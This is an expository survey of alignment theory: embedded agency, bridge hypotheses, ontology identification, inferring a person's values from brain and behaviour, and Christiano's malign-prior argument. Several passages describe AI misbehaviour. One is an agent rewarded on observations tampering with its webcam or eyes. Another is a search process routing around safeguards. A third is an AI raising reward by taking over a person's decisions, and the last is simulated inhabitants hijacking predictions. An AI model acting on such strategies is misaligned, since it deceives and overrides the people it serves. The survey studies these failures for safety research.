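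The set of environments should include only those that contain the agent, since most Turing machines don't run its algorithm anywhere. But no one had satisfactorily defined what it means for a machine to contain an algorithm. The set must also include the real world, whose physics may surprise us as quantum mechanics surprised Newton's successors.

The score is no easier to define. An agent inside the world can build a better sensor, or make its surroundings duller and therefore easier to predict, and it isn't clear whether either should earn points. The environment can also change the agent's internals, so the boundary between agent and environment can move during the test. The weighting should also favour simple worlds, but simplicity is hard to define for a set of "possible realities" that nobody has specified.

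A further obstacle is that an agent inside the world is smaller than the world and can't compute all of it, whereas Solomonoff's predictor contains every possible environment. Such an agent needs a way to assign probabilities to the results of computations it can't finish. Soares thought there was no satisfactory theory of how to do this.

### Soares's interaction problem

The second problem adds actions. Hutter's version scores an agent by its total reward, and in 2007 Legg and Hutter turned this into a measure of intelligence:

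LH(A) = Σ_M 2^(−⟨M⟩) R(A, M)

R(A, M) is the total reward A receives from M, which cannot exceed 1. AIXI is the ideal solution to this problem, apart from some minor defects.

Soares's counterexample is the Heating Up game. A box contains ten prizes. An agent can take one with action P or all ten with action X, which requires a very intensive computation to crack the box open. A thermometer destroys the prizes if the agent gets too hot.

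No machine M in Hutter's framework can represent this game. Suppose two agents both output X, one after taking a shortcut and the other after a long calculation that overheats its processor. M receives the same action from both, so it has to give them the same reward, but in the real game only the first agent gets a reward.

To score agents in the real game, one would have to find the agent in the environment and decide what it "could have done". If the agent and environment are both deterministic, the agent outputs only one thing, and it is unclear what "would happen" if the part of the world labelled "agent" did something else.

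Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, considers the Heating Up game a poor example. If an approximation of AIXI controls which computations its hardware runs, it will learn which ones make it hot; otherwise, the game is unfair to it. Wyeth prefers the example of a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its processor and makes it misbehave. Because AIXI plans its own actions and never predicts them, it would keep returning to those rooms, each time planning to behave properly.

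Soares had another objection to Hutter's version that would apply even if agent and environment were separate. The formula bases an agent's reward on what it observes, not what actually happens, so the agent could cheat as the diamond-making AI could with its webcam. Expensive safeguards might not help, because a strong search process can find ways around them that nobody considered. In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary search to design a circuit that would produce an oscillating signal. The search found one that worked as a radio and picked up signals from nearby computers.

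### Ontology identification

If the score depends on what actually happens, it must be a function of the world program. Soares returns to the diamond-making AI. Its goal is stated in terms of chemistry, but its model may use quantum fields or something nobody has thought of yet. Finding the things in the model that the goal refers to is called ontology identification.

Cai's world contains a small version of the problem. Suppose Cai's goal is to make as many tiles grey as possible. If we swap the words "white" and "grey" in both the laws and the bridge of hypothesis A, the new hypothesis is just as long and predicts the same colours forever, but it leads Cai to make as many as possible of the tiles that A calls white. The designers could avoid this by defining grey tiles as the ones that look magenta. But that would tie the goal to Cai's sensations, and Cai could then satisfy it by tampering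 with its eyes.

A chemist who learned that atoms have nuclei would redefine carbon as any atom with six protons. When Soares was writing, no one had a formula that would make an AI adapt any goal to any new physics in this way. Soares expected many borderline cases when matching old concepts to new ones. For example, carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, and the original goal doesn't specify whether diamonds made of it count.

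Borderline cases become moral questions when a goal concerns people. A goal that refers to "persons" might have to be rewritten in terms of brain regions and abilities, and the new definition would determine, perhaps by accident, how much chimpanzees matter. Defining Ana in terms of neurons would likewise determine whether she is still the person in charge after a stroke.

One partial remedy is to restrict the AI to hypotheses that are causal diagrams. Designers could then refer to "whatever causes the pictures of diamonds" or "whatever causes the answers in Ana's file", which they can't do with an arbitrary Turing machine. But this could fail in the same way as the restriction to classical atoms if the simplest permitted diagram described a computer running some other program.

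### One bridge for the camera and another for Ana

An AI that serves Ana needs two bridges. One connects its own data with physics, for instance by specifying which charges in a memory chip make up the word "no" in the file. The other connects Ana's physical state with what she reports or judges. MIRI worked mostly on the first. In a footnote to *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, Bensinger explains that an agent has to relate its own mental categories to physics but can more easily avoid doing so for someone else's. An AI whose goal refers to Ana's judgments has to do it for hers as well.

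The AI's predictions test the first bridge constantly. If it has misidentified the memory chip, it will soon predict the wrong words. Nothing tests the second bridge in this way. To predict that "no" will appear in the file, the AI needs only the physics of Ana's brain, her fingers and the keyboard, followed by the bridge from the chip to its data. It doesn't have to know which pattern in her brain was the judgment. If q is the world program, b₁ the bridge for the AI's data and b₂ the bridge for Ana's judgments, then

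P(data | q, b₁, b₂) = P(data | q, b₁)

The relative prior weight of two versions of b₂ that go with the same q and b₁ therefore depends only on their lengths, as with any pointers that agree on all the data. Suppose one version takes 200 bits and identifies Ana's judgment with the movement of her fingers, while another takes 230 bits and identifies it with a pattern in her cortex. The finger version then has about a billion times the prior weight of the cortex version.

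The designers could test b₂ by requiring it to reproduce the recorded answers. This would eliminate any version that pointed at a rock or at the wrong person. But while everything works normally, Ana's conclusion, her finger movements, the signal from the keyboard and the contents of the file all agree, so a bridge to any of them would pass. For the rare cases where they differ, the designers would have to supply the correct answers from another source.

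Perhaps the AI could instead learn a general theory of how thoughts correspond to matter, test it by checking which states of its own memory chips go with which conclusions as it reasons, and apply it to Ana. But a theory that works for chips may have many equally good extensions to neurons, and the AI would again have to choose among them by simplicity.

### Doing without bridges

Bensinger doubted that even an agent with a complete understanding of itself could drop the bridge between its data and its physics, because learning requires something that brings in new information and something else that the information changes. If Cai kept its colours and its theories but had no bridge between them, it would collect data but never learn from it.

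The only possible exception Bensinger knew of was updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. A UDT agent chooses a policy that specifies an action for every possible input, rather than revising its hypotheses as data arrive. It compares policies by considering what would happen in each world program if every computation equivalent to its own followed a given policy, so it never has to decide which of those computations it is. Bensinger said he didn't understand UDT well enough to judge whether this solves the problem.

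There are reasons to doubt that UDT removes the need for a bridge hypothesis. A policy that maps inputs to actions already assumes a fixed input channel. The agent must also recognise computations equivalent to its own in a world program. That is close to asking whether the program contains an algorithm, an undefined notion that troubled Soares. And at best, UDT removes the bridge only for the AI's own data. To compare policies by how well they serve Ana, the agent has to find her in each world program, so it still needs a bridge hypothesis for locating her.

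### What a Cartesian agent can learn about its hardware

Defenders of AIXI reply that its blind spot is smaller than the anvil story suggests. Suppose AIXI has seen anvils crush other cameras and their pictures go blank. A program that applies the same physics to every camera is shorter than one that makes an exception for AIXI's own, so AIXI should expect a blank picture if an anvil hits its camera. It can treat death as an endless blank picture with a bad reward, and its trainers can punish it early on for taking risks.

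Hutter adds that people who believed in an immaterial soul mostly got along fine. But people also feel pain, and those born unable to feel it often injure themselves severely. Ordinary caution may therefore come more from pain, which acts as a built-in penalty, than from a correct theory of the mind. Designers could give AIXI a similar penalty, but they would have to foresee which kinds of damage it should cover.

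AIXI can also model some interference with its decisions as part of its environment. If a fault makes its left arm move whenever it chooses to move the right, AIXI can treat this as an environment in which the controls are swapped, as long as it can distinguish what it chose from what its body did. Wyeth and Hutter devised a variant, which Wyeth calls hardened AIXI, that recalculates at every step which actions it would have chosen in the past. It can then attribute any difference between those actions and the ones actually taken to outside interference, and learn when to expect more.

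These replies make it plausible that a Cartesian agent could protect its hardware reasonably well, but they don't help it find Ana. AIXI's goal is a sum of rewards in its own percepts, so nothing in that goal refers to her, however much AIXI learns about the physics of her brain.

### Universal agents inside their worlds

The obvious way to put AIXI inside its world is to treat its actions as more data. Wyeth and Hutter study joint AIXI, which does this by applying the universal prior to the whole sequence of actions and percepts. They prove that joint AIXI can fail in a trivial environment where each percept repeats the last action. For some sequences of actions, the probability it gives to the correct percepts approaches zero as the sequence gets longer, while the probability given by AIXI's own prior never drops below a fixed positive value.

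The proof relies on an adversary who chooses a sequence of actions that joint AIXI might never choose itself. But Wyeth and Hutter also show that the agent eventually predicts any deterministic computable environment correctly, whatever actions it takes, if it rescales the universal prior's probabilities for the next symbol to add up to exactly 1. Without rescaling, these probabilities can add up to less than 1. Whether the result extends to random environments is an open problem.

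AIXI can't have a correct hypothesis about itself, because it is uncomputable and all its hypotheses are computable. In 2015, researchers at MIRI found a way around this with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will output, even programs that use the device. It avoids contradictions by answering some questions at random. An agent that uses the oracle can be included in its own set of hypotheses.

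Wyeth combines such an oracle with a joint prior over actions and percepts. The resulting agent plans only its next action and predicts the later ones, so it can learn that it tends to misbehave in radioactive rooms. This also means it may not trust itself. For example, an agent that swims well and wants to reach another island may refuse to jump into the water because it isn't sure it will choose to swim once there. Wyeth tried to prove that an agent with enough confidence in itself would act almost optimally, but has since marked the proof as broken.

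*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a similar idea for worlds with several agents. Each agent considers hypotheses about whole "universes", which include the agent's own behaviour, and predicts its own actions along with its percepts. With reflective oracles, the agents can form consistent predictions of one another. Meulemans and colleagues also prove that the universal prior leads such an agent to treat its own behaviour as evidence about others, because a universe whose agents resemble one another has a shorter description. This somewhat supports the hope that an AI could use what it knows about itself to understand Ana. But the theorem is about predicting what others do, and an AI could predict every word Ana types without knowing which of her brain states are judgments.

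Other researchers have worked on what it means for a world to contain an agent. In 2012 Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed a model in which the agent is just a collection of bits on the environment's tape. Wyeth and Hutter think the model captures every problem of embeddedness but assumes too little to be a useful theory of intelligence. Soares objects that to use it, someone must supply a probability distribution that already describes our beliefs about the environment. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) treats the agent as a computation simulated by an environment that can run any algorithm. It also uses that environment as the reference machine for measuring description length, so the choice of programming language depends on the agent's world.

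None of these definitions specifies which of the many computations in a world is Ana's. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) later replaced bridge rules with a mathematical operation that determines which computations a physical universe runs. This operation could in principle apply to a person as well as to an AI.

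## From a brain found in the physics to what the person values (2015–2019)

Suppose a rule can find Ana's brain in a world program and return the state of every particle in it. The AI still doesn't know what she values, because the physical description doesn't label anything as a wish or a mistake. Between 2015 and 2019, two researchers each wrote down a complete rule for deriving a person's values from a physical description. Two others showed that a person's behaviour doesn't determine what they want, even if we favour simple explanations of that behaviour.

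### The preferences of a pattern

Oesterheld (2018), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, works with cellular automata, which are grids of cells, each in one of a few states, that change step by step according to a fixed rule. A structure is any finite set of cells together with their states, so it could be a brain or a random patch of the grid. A history is the whole sequence of grid states over time, and a utility function u assigns a number to every possible history. Because the model contains only cells, the formula has to determine which utility functions belong to which structures, whereas economists usually take each agent's utility function as given.

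Oesterheld considers how we would study a very odd organism. We might put it in different environments and see what it does to them. If it raises some quantity everywhere, it may want that quantity raised, unless the quantity would have gone up anyway. Entropy, a measure of disorder, increases almost everywhere, so we don't say that an organism wants more of it. Bayes' theorem makes this precise:

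P(u | str@i) = P(str@i | u) × P(u) / P(str@i)

Here str@i means that the structure str exists at time step i. P(u) is the prior over utility functions, and Oesterheld suggests using Solomonoff's prior. P(str@i | u) is the probability that a roughly rational agent who wanted to maximise u would choose to have str exist at time step i. P(str@i) is the sum of the numerator over all utility functions, which makes the resulting probabilities add up to 1.

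A structure has no hidden "true intention" that the formula could get right or wrong, so Oesterheld uses an imaginary chooser, treating "u is the goal of this structure" as equivalent to "someone whose goal was u chose this structure". This reverses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which we predict what an object will do by assuming it pursues its goals rationally.

### What the priors decide

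Suppose four cells, each black or white, sit next to a cell that works as a lamp. Only one of the four cells' 16 possible patterns lights the lamp, and that is the pattern we find. We consider two utility functions. L is 1 if the lamp lights and 0 otherwise. N is always 0, so someone with this utility function doesn't care what happens.

Suppose a chooser with goal L picks the working pattern with probability 3/4. A chooser with goal N has no reason to prefer any pattern and picks this one with probability 1/16. The pattern is therefore 12 times as likely under L as under N.

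If N takes 5 bits to describe and L takes 15, N starts with 1,024 times the weight of L. The final odds are 1,024 to 12 in favour of N, so the probability that the pattern "wants" the lamp lit is about 1.2%. With the same grid but a programming language that has a short word for the lamp, L might take only 7 bits. N would then start with 4 times the weight of L, and the probability of L would be 75%.

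The prior matters less for larger structures, provided the candidate goals would lead to different choices. If the structure had 40 cells and only one of its trillion or so patterns lit the lamp, that pattern would be about 800 billion times as likely under L, and a ten-bit difference in description length would hardly matter. But if the same pattern were also the only one that rang a bell, "ring the bell" would explain it exactly as well as "light the lamp", however many cells there were, and any preference between them would have to come from the prior. A human brain likewise serves many ends at once. Ana's brain keeps her fed, earns her a salary and may help spread her genes.

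### A sum over every structure

Oesterheld defines the welfare of a structure as its expected utility, Σ P(u | str@i) u(h), where h is the actual history and the sum runs over all utility functions. In the example, lighting the lamp raises the pattern's welfare by 0.012 in one language and 0.75 in the other. The value of a whole history is then

Σ_i Σ_str Σ_u P(u | str@i) u(h)

The middle sum covers every finite set of cells at every time step, so nobody has to decide which structures are agents. This includes rocks, but Oesterheld expects rocks to get high probabilities only for constant utility functions like N, which add the same amount whatever anyone does. The result is a formal version of preference utilitarianism, the view that we should satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible.

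This removes the need for an address, but the goal no longer refers specifically to Ana. An AI that wanted to serve only her would need her address again to pick her term out of the sum. The sum also counts her more than once, because it includes her brain, her brain with one cell missing, and her brain together with a cell on Mars. A region of n cells contains 2^n sets of cells, so bigger brains could count for exponentially more unless nearly all these sets get constant utility functions. Oesterheld warns that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the total, and that this is hard to check because the formula is incomputable.

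The formula leaves other choices open. The functions u and 2u express the same preferences, but 2u counts twice as much in the sum. In an infinite world the sum may diverge or depend on the order of its terms, so Oesterheld suggests comparing two histories by adding up the differences between them. Computing P(str@i | u) also requires a theory of rational choice, and decision theorists still disagree about which one is right.

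Ana's mistakes cause a further problem. Suppose she smokes and wishes she didn't. Someone who wanted her to be healthy would hardly have chosen a brain that craves cigarettes, so the formula treats the craving as evidence that health is not her goal. The formula might rate her brain as better suited to the ends of natural selection than to her own. In *The Easy Goal Inference Problem Is Still Hard*, Christiano similarly argues that if there is a principled answer to what the human brain is optimising, it is most likely something like reproductive success, which isn't the answer we want.

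### Ku's decision algorithms

June Ku, a programmer with a background in academic philosophy, built MetaEthical.AI, a scheme that starts from the brain. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* (2019) assumes unlimited computation and a complete causal model of the world and the adult human brains in it. The program receives each brain as a separate input, so someone must already have located Ana's. Ku wrote the scheme in setlX, a programming language based on set theory. By Ku's account, the only uncomputable step is measuring Kolmogorov complexity, though the rest would take far too long on any real computer.

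The program begins by matching each brain with a decision algorithm, which describes the brain in terms of degrees of belief and preferences instead of neurons. An implementation function translates brain states into states of the algorithm. *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* (2019) explains that letting the brain's physics run and then translating must always give the same result as translating first and then letting the algorithm run. For example, if Ana's brain state translates as "thinks it is raining and wants to stay dry", and the algorithm then chooses to take an umbrella, her next brain state must translate as that choice.

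Many algorithms could meet this condition, so Ku adds further criteria. The algorithm should compress the brain's causal behaviour well and explain as much of it as possible. Its beliefs should obey the laws of probability, and its decisions should serve its own goals. Philosophers call this preference for coherent, rational interpretations "charity".

The program must then work out what Ana's thoughts are about. In Ku's theory, the most basic mental contents are sense data, which refer only to their own occurrence. All other contents are built from these through logic and causal reasoning, so "apple" might mean something like "whatever causes these sensations of redness and sweetness".

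A commenter on *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong* (2021) gave the example of a thermostat, in which a metal spring opens and closes a switch. We can't tell the thermostat's goal by looking inside it, because the goal depends on whether the switch controls a heater or an air conditioner. Ku answered that such simple systems refer only to their own sensory states. A mind refers to outside things once its reasoning about causes makes "the cause of this sensation" a better explanation of its workings than "this sensation". The commenter asked for whom this explanation was better. Someone who could calculate the physics of the whole brain would predict Ana perfectly without mentioning beliefs or desires.

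An AI with unlimited computing power could do that, so it would need a psychological explanation only because Ku's criteria require one. The criteria can also conflict, and the designers have to decide how to weigh them. If Ana refuses to fly, she may have a false belief about how often planes crash, or she may hate airports. An AI that attributed only true beliefs to her would favour the second explanation, and might then build nicer airports instead of reassuring her.

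Ku doesn't take Ana's present preferences as final, because people also have higher-order standards for deciding what to value. The program simulates all the ways Ana's life could continue and combines the values she ends up with in each. It gives more weight to continuations that better satisfy her own standards, are more likely, and leave her recognisably the same person. It then translates her values into events in the world and combines them with everyone else's.

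One critic objected that what one person considers a bias may be a matter of taste to someone else. Ku replied that a change in values is a distortion if anything other than Ana's higher-order standards causes it. This helps only if the program has already distinguished her standards from her habits. Ku considers the scheme better than Christiano's 2012 proposal, which extrapolates the entire person, biases included. But in Christiano's scheme the simulated people can argue about what counts as a bias, whereas Ku's program must decide this by formula.

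### Splitting behaviour into planner and reward

Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), studied how far behaviour alone can settle it. They assume that the AI already knows Ana's policy π, which specifies what she does in every possible situation. The AI tries to explain the policy as

π = p(R)

R is a reward function, which gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner p turns a reward function into a policy and contains all of Ana's skill, forgetfulness and bias.

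Their first theorem is that for any reward function, some planner produces π. The proof is trivial, since a planner can ignore the reward and always return π. Ana's behaviour is therefore compatible with her wanting anything.

Behaviour excludes no reward function, so it puts no useful limit on how badly the AI might serve her. A policy's regret is the difference between the reward it earns and the most any policy could earn. Everitt and colleagues had shown in 2017 that for every policy there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half of the largest possible regret. The AI can't rule out that this reward function is hers.

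This result holds even when we favour simple hypotheses, as Occam's razor recommends, though results of this kind usually don't. The table shows five ways of explaining the same policy.

| Planner | Reward function | What this implies about Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible: pursues the reward with ordinary human biases | What she really values | She sometimes makes mistakes |
| Indifferent: returns π whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She wants nothing |
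| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She never makes a mistake |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She always does the worst thing |
| Reversed: does what the sensible planner would do for the opposite reward | The negative of what she values | She wants the opposite of what she seems to want |

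The indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy explanations are all among the shortest possible. In any other explanation, including the sensible one, applying the planner to the reward function gives π, and a few more lines of code turn π into any of these three. Each is therefore longer than the sensible explanation by at most the length of those lines.

Getting from π to the sensible explanation requires specifying which of Ana's actions are mistakes and how bad each one is. Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture that this takes many bits. They can't prove it, because nobody has a formal definition of "sensible", but they give some evidence. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible planner would have to include details like that. People also disagree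 about what is rational, both across and within cultures, and the same person may answer differently if the questions are reordered. The explanation must therefore specify whose judgment it follows and on which occasion.

Suppose the extra lines take 50 bits, while the information about Ana's mistakes takes 10,000. The greedy explanation would then be 9,950 bits shorter than the sensible one and have 2^9,950 times its prior weight. More observations wouldn't change this ratio, because both explanations predict the same actions. An AI that adopted the greedy explanation and acted in Ana's place would do whatever she would have done, including making her mistakes.

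The reversed explanation sounds more alarming. Reversing both the planner and the reward takes one short instruction, so this explanation differs in length from the sensible one by only a few bits. Which of the two is shorter may depend on the programming language.

Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest, but they would need to have that explanation first. The same is true of designing a language with a short code for Ana herself.

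Penalising running time doesn't solve the problem either. The greedy planner looks slow, since it has to compute Ana's policy again for every action it considers. But an appendix in the longer version of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* shows that a short piece of code can recognise this case and compute the policy only once. Others suggested requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex, but one could meet that requirement by using the indifferent explanation in some situations and the greedy one in the rest.

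Another appendix considers an AI that has found a sensible reward function and can influence Ana's behaviour. Since she doesn't pursue her own goals perfectly, the AI can increase her reward by taking control of her decisions. If it also gives a small probability to the hypothesis that she values whatever she comes to pursue, it might gain by making her pursue something very easy to achieve.

### Noise as complicated as the brain

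Christiano had come to a similar view without the theorems. In the "easy goal inference problem", an AI has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano considered even this problem wide open. A perfectly accurate model of Ana would let the AI do only what she would do. To do better, it needs a model of her mistakes to know which parts of her behaviour to discard.

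In the usual error model, people choose rationally with some random noise. Christiano suspected that an accurate model of the noise would be as complicated as the brain. For example, to predict what Ana will overlook when she is in a hurry, the noise model has to describe how she thinks. Most of the explanation's length would then come from the noise model, and the reward function may be just a convenient summary of a small part of her behaviour. Giving the overall model a slot labelled "utility function" doesn't help, because it could predict Ana's next action by other means and then fill the slot with a function that rewards that action, which is a less obvious form of the greedy explanation.

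### What extra assumptions make possible

Yet people judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and can't have learned these from observation alone. Mindermann and Armstrong call these normative assumptions. One might be that an action someone bitterly regrets was probably a mistake. They hope a few such assumptions would be enough for an AI to infer the rest from data.

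Strong assumptions already work well for narrow tasks. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, often assumes that people are more likely to choose better actions, according to a fixed formula. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how researchers used it on 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers weigh time, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%. Christiano thought such methods could handle driving from one place to another, where people are roughly rational, but probably not designing a city.

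*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents a theorem that even a known planner determines the reward function only up to a "potential". Roughly, adding a bonus for entering a situation and subtracting it on leaving doesn't change what the person does. This ambiguity is much less serious than the planner problem, because an AI that maximised either version of the reward in the same environment would behave the same way.

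If the designers know what form a bias takes, they can estimate its strength. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) assumes that people plan with a simplified picture of their surroundings. It uses their behaviour, including in driving scenarios, to infer which kinds of object they tend to leave out.

With weaker assumptions about a person, an observer can learn less about what they value. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider a person who is still finding out what they like. An observer who assumes only that the person's average regret shrinks toward zero can learn which action is best for them, but not how much better it is. The observer learns the best action by treating the person's latest action as the only thing they value, which closely resembles the greedy explanation. To learn the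 strength of the person's preferences as well, the observer must assume that their choices follow a particular formula. An AI serving Ana would need those strengths to decide, for example, whether a likely improvement is worth a small chance of disaster.

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that some biases cannot be detected from a person's actions alone. Suppose a slot machine pays out 80% of the time, but Ana fails to notice a quarter of her wins. She will behave exactly like an attentive player whose machine pays out 60% of the time. In simulations, classifiers that saw only the actions did no better than guessing, but an observer who also saw the payouts could identify the biased player. Ana's AI could read the payouts from the world program, but only if it already knew which events count as payouts for her.

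Experiments can reveal some other biases. People with confirmation bias discount evidence against what they already believe. If an observer secretly makes one option fail repeatedly, a biased person keeps choosing it after an unbiased person would have given up. In simulations, about 16 failures in a row were enough to reveal the bias, but Biechy and colleagues consider that far too disruptive to impose on real people. The same test can't detect Ana's habit of missing wins, because it produces only losses.

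### Looking inside the brain

All these results concern behaviour, but a world program also contains the workings of Ana's brain. The longer version of Mindermann and Armstrong's paper uses a poker game to show why examining the brain could help. Alice holds a very strong hand against Bob, who is betting confidently, and she decides to call. She may want his money, or she may want to seduce him and hope to flatter him by letting him win, and in this hand those two goals are exact opposites.

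Alice's algorithm could show whether she is trying to win or lose. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's confident manner and calls if it is below one half. Alice calls in both cases, but she is trying to win in the first and lose in the second.

This works only because the programmer has given the variables names such as "probability of winning". Without the names, the AI would have to work out that a certain number stands for Alice's chances. Neurons don't come with names, so the designers would need something like Ku's theory of meaning to supply them. Still, the brain's structure rules out some explanations that are consistent with behaviour. For instance, an indifferent planner that stores Ana's whole policy as a table looks nothing like a brain that compares options before it acts. The designers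 would have to assume that resemblance to the brain matters, which is another normative assumption, though a fairly modest one.

### Asking for a verdict

The AI could also use the verdict Ana would reach after careful thought, as Christiano's 2012 scheme does, instead of trying to split her into a planner and a reward function. The AI then has to predict what Ana would say, and it can partly test those predictions by asking her questions. No such test exists for a proposed list of her true values.

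Mindermann and Armstrong's evidence also counts against this approach, because people's judgments about themselves change with trivial details such as the order of the questions. But here the designers can respond by choosing the conditions, for example by letting Ana see the questions in several orders, think for a month and consult people she trusts. They would still have to decide what to do if she gave one verdict after a month and the opposite after a year.

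## Whether simulated worlds would capture the pointer (since 2016)

An AI that acts on Ana's considered verdict before she has reached it must predict the verdict, and the prediction comes from whichever hypotheses have the most weight. One of the four programs that could reproduce Ana's typing computes a different universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours. In 2016 Christiano argued that such hypotheses may have most of the weight whenever someone uses the universal prior to make an important decision. The predicted verdict would then be whatever those inhabitants chose to output.

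### Christiano's premises

Christiano's example is an AI that predicts the next bits from its camera, but the argument works the same way for an AI that predicts the next words in Ana's file. It has four premises:

1. Some very short programs compute universes in which intelligent life evolves and spreads.
2. Some of that life wants to influence people in other universes who rely on the universal prior.
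3. It can work out which parts of its universe a short program would be likely to print, and control what is there.
4. It can concentrate on the data that important decisions depend on.

Christiano expects that a Turing machine with two to four internal states can compute a universe rich enough for life. If the machine has one tape and two symbols, the instructions for four states fit in 32 bits. Life adds nothing to the program's length, because it develops from the simulated universe's laws, as Ana did from ours.

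The inhabitants, or "simulators", would be acting for the sake of other universes. For example, they might want happy people to exist in as many universes as possible. Perhaps few civilisations care about this, but if one in a thousand makes the attempt, that adds only ten bits. A civilisation could also use a lottery to decide whether to act, and a 1% chance of acting adds less than seven bits. Losing a few bits makes little difference to a hypothesis that is far ahead. If it has 1,000 times the weight of its only rival, it has 99.9% of the total, and after losing one bit it has 500 times the weight and still 99.8% of the total.

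The simulators can't observe the rule that selects what their program prints, but once they understand their own physics, they can list the shortest candidates and put a message at the locations those rules would select. In a universe that starts as a grid with a single coloured cell, one obvious location is that cell, and another is the most energetic collision in history. The program must also start printing only after life has evolved and studied the question. Specifying a very late date could take many bits, but the rule might instead be to start when a certain pattern first appears, and the simulators could produce that pattern whenever they were ready.

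The simulators can also ignore nearly all the data in existence. They would examine many possible universes, find the places where someone relies on the universal prior for something important, and print copies of the data those people feed to it. If one data stream in a quadrillion is important enough, ignoring the rest saves about 50 bits. The simulators would print Ana's real answers until the AI needed her verdict on a plan that interested them, and then they would print a verdict of their own choosing.

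### Comparing description lengths

Whether this works depends on how the total bits needed for two hypotheses compare. The intended hypothesis must describe our physics, plus an address and an extraction rule for Ana's file. The simulators' hypothesis must describe their physics and their channel, meaning the rule for what to print. It also needs bits for the chance that they attempt this at all, and for the share of their attention that goes to Ana's file. The numbers in this table are invented.

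| Intended hypothesis | Bits | Simulators' hypothesis | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics of our universe | 1,000 | Physics of their universe | 1,000 |
| Address of Ana's file | 340 | Channel | 200 |
| Extraction rule | 460 | Chance that they try | 10 |
| | | Share of attention | 100 |
| Total | 1,800 | Total | 1,310 |

Attention adds 100 bits if the simulators divide their efforts evenly among 2^100 data streams. As before, the simulators' own work adds none.

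On these numbers, the simulators' hypothesis is 490 bits shorter than the intended one and has 2^490 times its weight. But if the channel takes 700 bits instead of 200, the simulators' total rises to 1,810 bits, and the intended hypothesis outweighs theirs by 1,024 to 1. Raising the number of bits for attention from 100 to 600 would have the same effect.

Christiano had reasons to expect that the simulators' channel would take few bits to specify. Ana's file is a pattern of magnetised spots on a disk moving through space, and whoever built the disk gave no thought to how a short program might find it. The simulators, however, can choose the most convenient place in their universe. Christiano thought that, as a group, they might start with more than a millionth or a billionth of the weight of all programs that do anything interesting. That corresponds to a penalty of 20 to 30 bits, before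 they divide their attention among data streams.

The 2025 essay *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* quotes at length Wei Dai's version of the comparison, in which most of the terms cancel. Two universes have the same physics and differ only in their starting conditions. A civilisation in one runs a trillion simulations of the other, each a full physical reconstruction with hidden machines that can change crucial events. Dai expects each reconstruction to have about the same weight as the original, so that together they far outweigh it.

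That follows if the original and every copy have addresses of the same length. But suppose a short address leads to the simulators' laboratory, and a serial number then picks out one copy. A serial number up to a trillion takes 40 bits, which cancels the advantage of having a trillion copies. The essay's author likewise denies that a trillion simulations have a trillion times the weight of one.

### Wrong predictions and wrong pointers

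If the simulators print "yes" and Ana then types "no", their program is ruled out, and Solomonoff's theorem limits the total prediction error. With a true hypothesis of 1,800 bits, as in the table, the expected sum of squared errors stays below about 624. This bound still allows hundreds of badly wrong predictions, and the simulators may need only one if the AI acts on it before Ana types anything.

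The theorem also doesn't cover Ana's answers. They depend on what the AI does, and the AI's actions depend on its predictions. The theorem applies only to computable processes, and a world that reacts to an ideal predictor isn't computable, because the predictor isn't.

Dai argues that the danger need not fade with time, because the simulators can end a simulation after each intervention and start another from the undisturbed history. The 2025 essay replies that a hypothesis must also specify the moment of the intervention, and few moments have short descriptions. For example, at most 1,023 moments can have descriptions shorter than ten bits. As such moments pass without interference, the AI should gradually conclude that nobody will interfere. The essay concedes that this could take many years and leave some doubt around important decisions.

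If nobody asks Ana a question, a false prediction of her answer is never corrected. Suppose the AI's goal refers to the answer she would give after thinking for a month about the redesign of her city. If she never spends that month, the simulators can lie about her answer without losing weight. In the discussion of the 2025 essay, one participant noted a similar danger for predictors in general, because a hypothesis with aims of its own could make false predictions only about options the AI is unlikely to choose.

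Christiano's 2012 scheme is an extreme case, since everything its model of Ana does after the recording is hypothetical. Christiano has also considered what would happen if people in a desperate situation used the universal prior to define a goal for the entire future. In a 2020 restatement of the argument, Xu concludes that simulators would care a great deal about such a decision, and that the goal would probably reflect some simulated universe. It might contain a fraction of human values if civilisations in different universes can bargain without communicating.

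The designers could test some hypothetical answers by actually asking Ana the questions. If they asked her a random one in every hundred questions, a hypothesis with 100 false answers would have a 37% chance of going undetected. But simulators who can compute our whole universe could also compute which questions would be chosen, unless physics is random, and answer those truthfully. The designers also couldn't test questions that Ana would need centuries to answer.

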